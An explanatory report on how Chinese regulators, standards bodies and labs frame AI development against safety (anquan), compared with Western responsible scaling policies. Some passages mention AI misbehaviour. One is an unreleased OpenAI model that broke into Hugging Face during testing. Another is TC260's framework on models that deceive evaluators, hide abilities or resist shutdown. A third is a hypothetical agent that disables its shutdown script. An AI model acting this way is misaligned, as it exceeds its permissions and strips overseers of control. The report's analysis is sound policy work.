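# How Chinese AI Institutions Understand the Balance Between AI Development and Safety

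## The Chinese institutions and the Western policies they are compared with

Chinese ministries, standards bodies and laboratories use their own terms for how progress in artificial intelligence (AI) relates to safety. The official formula pairs "development and security". Researchers have added other terms, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should rise together. Much of the discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The usual Western point of comparison is the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer publicly commits to add safeguards or hold back when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability.

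The comparison easily goes wrong because a Chinese text may come from a regulator that can punish a company or from a laboratory that can only publish. Western policies also change so often that a year-old account may describe promises that no longer hold. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) adds to the difficulty because it covers both "safety", the absence of accidental harm, and "security", protection from hostile acts and threats to the state. An *anquan* assessment under a Chinese regulation may check for political content, while a Chinese computer scientist may use the same word for keeping a model under human control.

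### Who holds what authority in China

Government departments hold the binding power over AI. The most visible is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has worked with other departments to issue rules on recommendation algorithms, on synthetic media such as deepfakes and, in 2023, on generative AI services. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says the immediate priority behind the early rules was "content security", which means keeping generated material from disturbing the information environment that the Communist Party manages. The 2023 regulation legally requires providers to carry out *anquan* assessments, but mainly to prevent politically sensitive output, which is different from requiring them to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

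Two ministries matter alongside the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the industry and has several research bodies under it. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control", though the norms are advisory. The National Development and Reform Commission, the macroeconomic planner, has also recently taken a larger role.

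TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance. Its best-known text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it issued in 2024 and revised in 2025 and 2026. The framework and most of the committee's standards are advisory, but a standard can gain force indirectly when a regulator treats compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a binding rule.

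The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, does most of the testing. *AI Safety in China #26* (Concordia AI, 2026) reports that CAICT extended its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that range. MIIT also guides the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium through which companies make voluntary pledges.

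Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are state-backed research institutes that build models and evaluate them for risks. A smaller body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), functions as the Beijing municipality's safety institute under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of the three can compel a developer to do anything. Singer and colleagues write that the quality and nature of such Chinese risk evaluations are sometimes unclear.

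Tsinghua University has no regulatory power either, but some of its senior figures have unusual access to China's leaders. Xue Lan, who heads its institute for AI governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that produced the 2021 norms. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping and has warned repeatedly that AI could destroy humanity. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs the university's centre for international security. Academics in China often bring policy ideas to the leadership, and university presidents are generally Party officials.

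Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise with no public authority. It convenes experts, contributes to international reports and wrote a risk framework for frontier models jointly with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its newsletter is a leading English-language source on Chinese AI safety policy, but Concordia takes part in much of the work it reports on.

Developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu AI must follow the regulations, but their further safety pledges are voluntary. Many release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This affects any comparison with Western policies, because a filter on a developer's own servers offers no protection when someone else runs the model without it.

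| Institution | Tie to the state | Authority over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Internet regulator | Binding |
| MIIT, MOST | Ministries | Binding in their fields; MOST's 2021 norms are advisory |
| TC260 | Standards committee under CAC guidance | Mostly advisory |
| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Advisory |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI | State-backed research institutes | None |
| Beijing-AISI | Serves the Beijing municipality | Advisory |
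| Tsinghua University groups | State university with close ties to leaders | None; they advise government |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | None |
| CnAISDA (see below) | Claims government support; exact tie unclear | None |
| Companies | Subject to regulation | None beyond their own products |

In practice the roles overlap. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), spread rapidly through China in early 2026, several bodies responded and no single one was responsible. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. The national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the software, while the AIIA tested cloud providers.

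Zhou Bowen is an example of this overlap. He directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in March 2026 he also became chair of TC260's new AI Safety Working Group, which took over the work from a group that also covered quantum computing and other emerging technologies. His four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for work towards mutual international recognition of test results. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more immediate: grading AI applications, agent safety, guardrails, chatbots with human-like personas, and data protection. They did not include capability thresholds for frontier models.

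The head of a laboratory that develops models thus leads the drafting of national standards for such models, alongside officials from state security and testing bodies. This gives his laboratory's concepts a direct route into national standards. However, the frameworks that Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes remain voluntary regardless of who chairs the working group, and TC260 documents remain advisory until a regulator or a law makes them binding.

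### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes

Foreign officials who look for a Chinese partner on frontier risks will probably deal with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). After Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks, in November 2023, several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent. During 2024, groups in both Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role. CnAISDA was launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, as a network that included most of them. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is also under MIIT. The center has little record in AI safety and may be there to represent industrial development. Singer and colleagues interpret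 the network structure as a way for the government to avoid choosing between the competing groups.

At its launch and in an English-language article, CnAISDA's backers presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it only partly resembles one. The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models itself. In June 2025 CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website existed only in English, and its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. Some of its members evaluate models, but they did so before the network existed. Fu Ying has written that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not determine which department gave the support.

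CnAISDA's message varies with the audience. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first. The document its founders circulated in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, differs in a similar way. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text proposes only to give early warning of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. This may just be loose translation, but a Western reader would take the English sentence as an endorsement of thresholds, the central device of responsible scaling, which the Chinese sentence does not endorse.

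### Responsible scaling as an if-then commitment

A responsible scaling policy is a company's attempt to bind itself to rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It then tests its models as they improve. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards, or holds the model back until they are ready. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a policy, because it requires these measures only if a model reaches the threshold.

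One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. The safeguards for such a model include automated filters on its inputs and outputs, controls on who can be exempted from the filters, continual searches for ways around them, and protection of the model's parameters against theft.

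OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels that require the company to hold back in different ways. A model at the "High" level may not go to users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Pausing development can leave a company behind its competitors, whereas pausing deployment loses it revenue for a time. In both cases the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result.

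### From the first policy to the current versions

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September of that year. OpenAI released a trial version of its framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published the third policy on 17 May 2024.

Later that month, sixteen companies made the practice an international pledge by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined afterwards. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no body enforces them. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

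Not every company that signed went on to publish a policy. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025, none of them Chinese. The twelve policies do not all have the full if-then structure. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. "Western policy" is a loose label, both because the policies vary and because the list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

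The three policies that matter most for comparison have changed as follows.

| Company and policy | First version | Later major versions | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 2.0, 15 October 2024; 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023 | None between | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
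| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 2.0, 4 February 2025; 3.0, 22 September 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

Published accounts give different version numbers mostly because they were written at different times. METR's survey describes Anthropic's version 2.2 and DeepMind's 3.0, which were current at the time, and Anthropic then issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of its smaller revisions were substantive. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk assessments. Version 3.4 again rewrote the definition of automated AI research, which Anthropic concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize".

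Google DeepMind builds its framework on "Critical Capability Levels", which it defines as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the change an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

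OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was doing so because it thought the text, which dated largely from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses the model against the old High and Critical levels.

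### What Anthropic's version 3 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. This implied that the company would stop if the safeguards were late. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, shows that the commitment always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed for delays in putting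 the required safeguards in place, but called for prompt interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if one company stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

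A duty to delay still applies in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
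- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that same argument. It will then delay until its own protections match theirs, as far as it can tell.

Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race if at least one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot find out whether any is. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite. The company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026) makes explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but neither statement obliges it to pause. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic does promise to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, regardless of competitors. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep even that promise.

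People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if others did not adopt similar commitments, though he grants that readers could easily have thought the commitment was firmer. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open statement to a promise that the company would break. They also report Anthropic's view that the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or a halt.

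These are fair points, but the new policy is still a significant change. Anthropic used to need a reason to lower strong safeguards, whereas it now starts from its existing safeguards and needs a reason to go further. The public and governments would also have learned something from a pause that they cannot learn from a written report. Instead of pausing, Anthropic offers Risk Reports every three to six months that explain its reasons for going ahead. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

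Version 2 of OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Yet in the summer of 2026, Constantin reports, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* of 18 August gave two reasons for concern. During a test, an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

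On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already made a new form of monitoring mandatory when training its most capable models, which added roughly a fifth to the computing needed. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored this way because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what that model could do.

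## "Development and security": the official formula and what it means

Chinese officials describe the relationship between AI progress and AI safety with a standard formula, *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), usually translated as coordinating "development and security". *Tongchou* means planning several things together as parts of one whole. Under the formula, officials should neither put off *anquan* until growth is assured nor suspend growth until every risk is gone. The formula has no rule for cases where one must give way to the other, and much of the disagreement about Chinese AI policy concerns those cases.

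### From national security doctrine to AI policy

The formula applies to more than AI. It is part of Xi Jinping's "holistic" approach to national security, which dates from 2014 and extends *anquan* well beyond defence. In a discussion in 文汇报 (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, the scholar Hui Zhibin said that risks to networks and data now reach into political, military, economic, cultural and social life. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, views security just as broadly. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the threats he described in April 2026: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, Chen (2026) also called the coordination of development and security part of "a major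 principle of our Party's governance". He noted that the Party's Central Committee had made it a principle of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030).

The government took the formula into AI diplomacy in October 2023. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (中国网信网, 2023), published on the internet regulator's website, it asked all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". At home, the Central Committee resolved in July 2024 to establish a system for supervising AI *anquan*. In *智能时代公共安全体系面临的技术挑战*, 曹, 盛 and 李 (2025) quote that decision and treat coordinating AI development with *anquan* as necessary for both healthy industrial growth and national security.

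Xi's own statements on AI address both development and security. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also risks the country had never faced, according to 张's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn, he called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

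Xi's most prominent statement came on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his first keynote in the event's nine-year history. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) summarises the speech in four points: openness and shared development; awareness of risk, with AI kept safe, secure and controllable; cultural diversity; and global governance by consensus. Kristy Loke, one of the contributors, considers openness central to all four. She also notes that Xi distinguished risks inside AI systems from risks outside them, which overlaps with the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. Triolo calls the remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and repeats a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me".

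In the same speech, Xi objected to other countries stretching the concept of national security. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) connects this complaint with Chen's later criticism of foreign technology controls. The complaint is awkward because the Chinese government's own concept of security includes culture and ideology.

### One word for two kinds of risk

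Official translators translate *anquan* as "security" in the 2023 initiative and as "safety" in the title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Two entries in the framework's chapter on "inherent" risks (those in the technology and the infrastructure it runs on) show why neither English word is enough.

The first entry is hallucination. A model learns from limited data about a complicated world, and its statistical judgements cannot be wholly reliable, so it sometimes invents things. English speakers would call this a reliability or safety problem, since it requires no intent to harm. The second entry is about supply chains. TC260 warns that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. English speakers would call this an economic or national security problem, and it can arise even if every model works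 perfectly.

The remedies also differ. Engineers can reduce hallucination by testing a model for longer before release, whereas the answer to an export ban is to build up domestic chipmaking as fast as possible. A call for "more *anquan*" can therefore be a reason to slow down or to speed up. A Western reader who assumes that safety must come at the expense of development will misread Chinese texts in which falling behind is an *anquan* risk.

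Officials routinely mix the two kinds. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the CAC named five groups of AI risk (钛媒体, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). Her list included both the emerging risk of extreme loss of control and the risk of "technological hegemony".

### Equal weight and first priority

TC260 opens its statement of principles with a long sentence on how the two aims relate. It begins with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security, a phrase from Chinese diplomacy. Three clauses then matter for the formula:

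- give equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重);
- take the promotion of AI innovation and development as the first priority (第一要务);
- take the effective prevention and defusing of AI *anquan* risks as the starting point and the end goal (出发点和落脚点).

Taken strictly, the first two clauses are inconsistent, because if two aims have equal weight, then neither comes first. The third clause adds to the inconsistency by putting risk prevention at both the beginning and the end. The sentence can be interpreted consistently in at least two ways.

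One way to reconcile the clauses is to read them as addressing different questions. "First priority" would name the main task of AI policy as a whole, "equal weight" would warn officials against neglecting either aim, and "starting point" would explain why a committee on cybersecurity is writing about AI. This reading removes the contradiction, but it would not help a regulator decide a difficult case. A similar problem affects the view of the Chinese legal scholars 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), who in *人工智能法* describe safety and development as "dialectically unified" and make equal weight the core aim of a future AI law. The two may well support each other over a decade, but a regulator deciding about one model this week may still have to choose between them.

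The other interpretation is that innovation is the default and safety is a minimum requirement. The framework's first detailed principle supports this. It recommends tolerance towards new technology, including regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies can experiment and make mistakes under controlled conditions. It then requires officials to hold the safety "bottom line" and to act promptly against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. On this interpretation, innovation takes priority until a risk reaches the bottom line, and then safety takes priority. This is the better interpretation, and it makes the sentence coherent, although "equal weight" then means little more than that both aims matter. It is still unclear where the bottom line lies, because "the public interest" is broad enough to cover almost anything and the principle doesn't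 say how large a risk must be to reach it.

The choice of interpretation can affect whether a product is released. Suppose a company has built an agent that would save hospitals a great deal of clerical work, but in a few tests the agent disabled the script meant to shut it down, a behaviour that TC260 describes in the framework. An official who gives development and security equal weight would compare the likely benefits and harms, and might allow a small trial. If innovation is the first priority, the company can sell the agent unless those who want to wait show that serious harm is likely. If defusing risk is the end goal, the company must fix the fault first. With a bottom line, the decision depends on whether an occasional failure to shut down threatens the public interest.

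OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more definite on this point because it includes a rule for holding back High-level models. TC260's sentence does not specify when a developer should stop, and because TC260's framework is advisory, developers would not be bound by a stopping point even if it specified one.

### Security as a condition of development

The first of the rival readings is that development and security do not usually conflict. It assumes that a country gains from AI mainly by using it widely. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compares AI competition to a marathon with a blurred finish line, won through large-scale use rather than a single technical breakthrough. The reading also assumes that people will not use what they do not trust. 马 (2026) reports in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* that Wu thinks ordinary users need to know how safe a system is before they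 dare to use it. He also thinks power companies and banks need to know what an error would cost and who would be liable before they dare to promote it, and regulators need ways to measure safety before they dare to regulate. If safety work supplies this knowledge, it speeds up development.

Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, made the same argument to 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, saying that innovation without safety cannot go far or proceed steadily. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells security, but that does not make him wrong.

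The argument works well for everyday failures. A bank that has seen a chatbot give false account balances will wait for a better one. The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because users can trust a system for years before the first disaster and have no commercial reason to demand protection against one. An official who cared about safety only as a condition of adoption would invest in reliability and data protection, but might do little about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

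### Security as a limit

On the second reading, the two aims sometimes conflict, and safety must then take priority. One of the clearer Chinese statements of this view is *从二阶防控到四阶规避* by 翁 (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He uses the metaphor of an AI "Chernobyl" for accidents whose damage reaches future generations and cannot be repaired by holding someone responsible afterwards. Ordinary risk management, which deals with how an accident happens and what follows, is not enough for such accidents, so he wants designers to set safety thresholds in advance, plan for the worst case and build in redundancy.

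This comes close to the reasoning behind responsible scaling policies. It requires someone who can recognise the unacceptable outcome before it occurs and someone with the authority to stop a project approaching it. The official formula provides for neither, although TC260's "bottom line" reflects the same instinct. Other Chinese scholars worry about erring in both directions. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, 姚 of Fudan University describes the national approach as "two hands, both strong" and warns that badly designed governance could stifle innovation, just as unchecked innovation could let risks grow out of control.

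### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that both readings wrongly apply an American opposition to China. She describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, about how fast the capabilities of frontier models should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. She thinks the main tension in China is between control and speed.

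Her argument has two main premises. The Party's most immediate worry is that the spread of AI could weaken its command over information, data and social order. Its industrial policy also puts exceptional weight on how fast people adopt AI, not only on how fast models improve. She assigns the aim of control to the Ministry of State Security and the CAC, and the aim of speed to the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT. Lee admits that the division is imperfect. For example, MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling synthetic content, and the CAC supervises the committee that wrote the safety framework.

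Control in this sense is different from safety. A chatbot could avoid every politically sensitive subject and still help a criminal break into a hospital's network, which is a safety problem that Lee's "control" would miss. A chatbot that refused all help with hacking but talked freely about Taiwan would break Chinese rules without endangering anyone. Officials may still feel that political control also gives them safety. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Those measures would do little about a copy of the model running on someone else's computers abroad.

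Each reading leads us to expect different behavior from officials. If safety is a condition of adoption, they should take it most seriously where distrust keeps customers from using AI. If it is a limit, they should stop some profitable uses of AI. If Lee is right, their strictest rules should concern information and political order.

### The test of Chen Yixin's essay

Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and he identified six categories of risk. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, lists them.

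| Category | What Chen describes |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheaper and faster to find flaws and exploit them |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI, Chinese users enter sensitive material into foreign products, and agents such as OpenClaw expose users' devices |
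| Unequal technological development | Certain countries use sanctions lists, export controls and closed ecosystems to hold others back |
| Strain on social governance | Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify bias, responsibility becomes unclear, and the law lags behind |
| Changes in warfare | Better algorithms can decide who has the initiative on the battlefield, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran |

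Chen's order fits Lee's account, since he starts with political security. None of his six categories is loss of control, and the Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that he does not mention human extinction either. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his remedies include a platform for risk monitoring and early warning, stronger security reviews, faster legislation, and research on domestic chips and software. He does not propose slowing down. Lee concludes that for Chen, security is "the political condition that allows development and adoption to continue". This is a political version of the first reading, with the Party, rather than the customer, needing confidence.

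Other parts of the essay fit Lee's opposition less well. Lee places Chen, the minister, on the side of control, but Chen's complaint about foreign technology controls and his account of warfare are both arguments for faster development. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates Chen as describing innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". TC260's framework also treats development as the default and security as the floor, so Chen's wording gives some support to the idea of security as a limit. But Chen does not identify a capability or a test result at which a developer would have to stop.

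The list in Chen's essay is good evidence of his ministry's priorities but weaker evidence of the whole government's, because a state security minister can be expected to begin with hostile forces. Wang Lihong, speaking for the CAC twelve days earlier, began with the technical fragility of AI and put extreme loss of control second.

### The test of the AI+ targets

The State Council announced the "AI+" initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. Cowhig lists its six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance, and global cooperation. According to Lee, it aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and new "intelligent terminals" (devices with AI built in) above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials have further incentives to build computing facilities and show that people are using them.

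These targets are the best evidence that speed of adoption is a goal in its own right. A superior can check in 2027 whether a province has reached 70 per cent, but "equal weight for *anquan*" comes with no figure to report. Officials who are judged by results will therefore tend to favour development, which has numerical targets, whatever the formula is meant to convey. Supporters of the first reading can answer that the targets also create a need for safety, since adoption cannot reach 90 per cent if the public distrusts the products. The rush to install OpenClaw partly supports this argument, because it led several agencies to publish safety advice in a hurry.

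The targets also raise a problem for Lee's argument. The governance area of AI+ includes public safety, law enforcement and the management of cyberspace. Wider adoption in these areas would give the state more control, so it would advance both of the aims that Lee says conflict. Her argument is most convincing for consumer chatbots and other tools that let citizens produce and spread information.

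### The test of the Cybersecurity Law

If *anquan* legally limited AI development, the limit would probably appear in a statute. In October 2025 China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It will also improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight, and encourage the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

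The article contains both halves of the formula but creates no new obligations for developers. It also does not address any particular danger, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes general action by the state. It interprets the article as a policy signal and as part of a strategy of adding AI clauses to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

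The formula has entered national law, but it does not limit frontier models. The rules that bind developers are mainly in the 2023 regulation on generative AI, and they focus on content. This is the strongest support for Lee, who writes that a Chinese developer usually worries less about a future capability threshold than about breaking a rule, especially one on politically sensitive material, and losing business as a result.

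### The objection that *anquan* includes political control

Alex Colville objected in 2025 to the growing belief that China and the West mean the same thing by AI safety. He was writing for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. He said Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had encouraged this belief. Singer had cited a December 2024 pledge by Chinese companies as a sign of "surprising consensus" on safeguards.

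Colville's case rests on standards that the authorities released in March 2025 and put into effect that November. Developers must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and check their models against 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and social stability. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write one set of sample questions, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as an attack on national unity. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December pledge contributed to the standards. Colville infers that these companies probably have this political meaning in mind when they promise "AI safety".

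He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test covered only a few questions and three models, but the answers match what the standards require.

One reply is that the political meaning does not exclude the others, since a government can want both to censor a model and to be able to switch it off. Colville grants that some of the 31 risks match international concerns. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the second version of TC260's framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. In the third version, TC260 discusses models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or resist being shut down,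 which are concerns unrelated to socialist values.

A second reply is that the meaning of *anquan* is changing. Triolo, in the report by Graylin and colleagues, writes that in China the term has mostly meant public order and a stable society, and that loss of control and chemical or biological weapons got less attention. He saw signs at the 2026 conference that this was starting to change. Since then *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, has warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), calls this the strongest such language in an outlet this authoritative, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

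Alvin Graylin attended the same conference as Triolo but got a different impression. His contacts close to the regulators said that safety in practice means security and information control. He found that the laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. The two accounts are compatible if Triolo is describing what leaders and researchers now discuss, and Graylin what regulators enforce. AI Safety in China reports that TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies do not mention loss of control either. It says they cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and give mass misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most serious level.

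Colville is therefore right about the rules that companies must obey, but Chinese experts and officials now worry about much more than those rules cover, as his critics argue. Developers must file a public chatbot with the CAC before they launch it. If the CAC rejected one because it resisted shutdown or could help build a weapon, that would be better evidence that the formula's meaning had changed than another speech or framework.

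## The AI-45° Law: safety and capability rising together

The official formula does not specify how much safety a given amount of development requires. Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed an answer using a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and AI safety on the vertical axis. Along a 45-degree line rising from the origin, every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. The AI-45° Law is the principle that AI development should stay close to this line over the long run.

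### From a conference speech to a position paper

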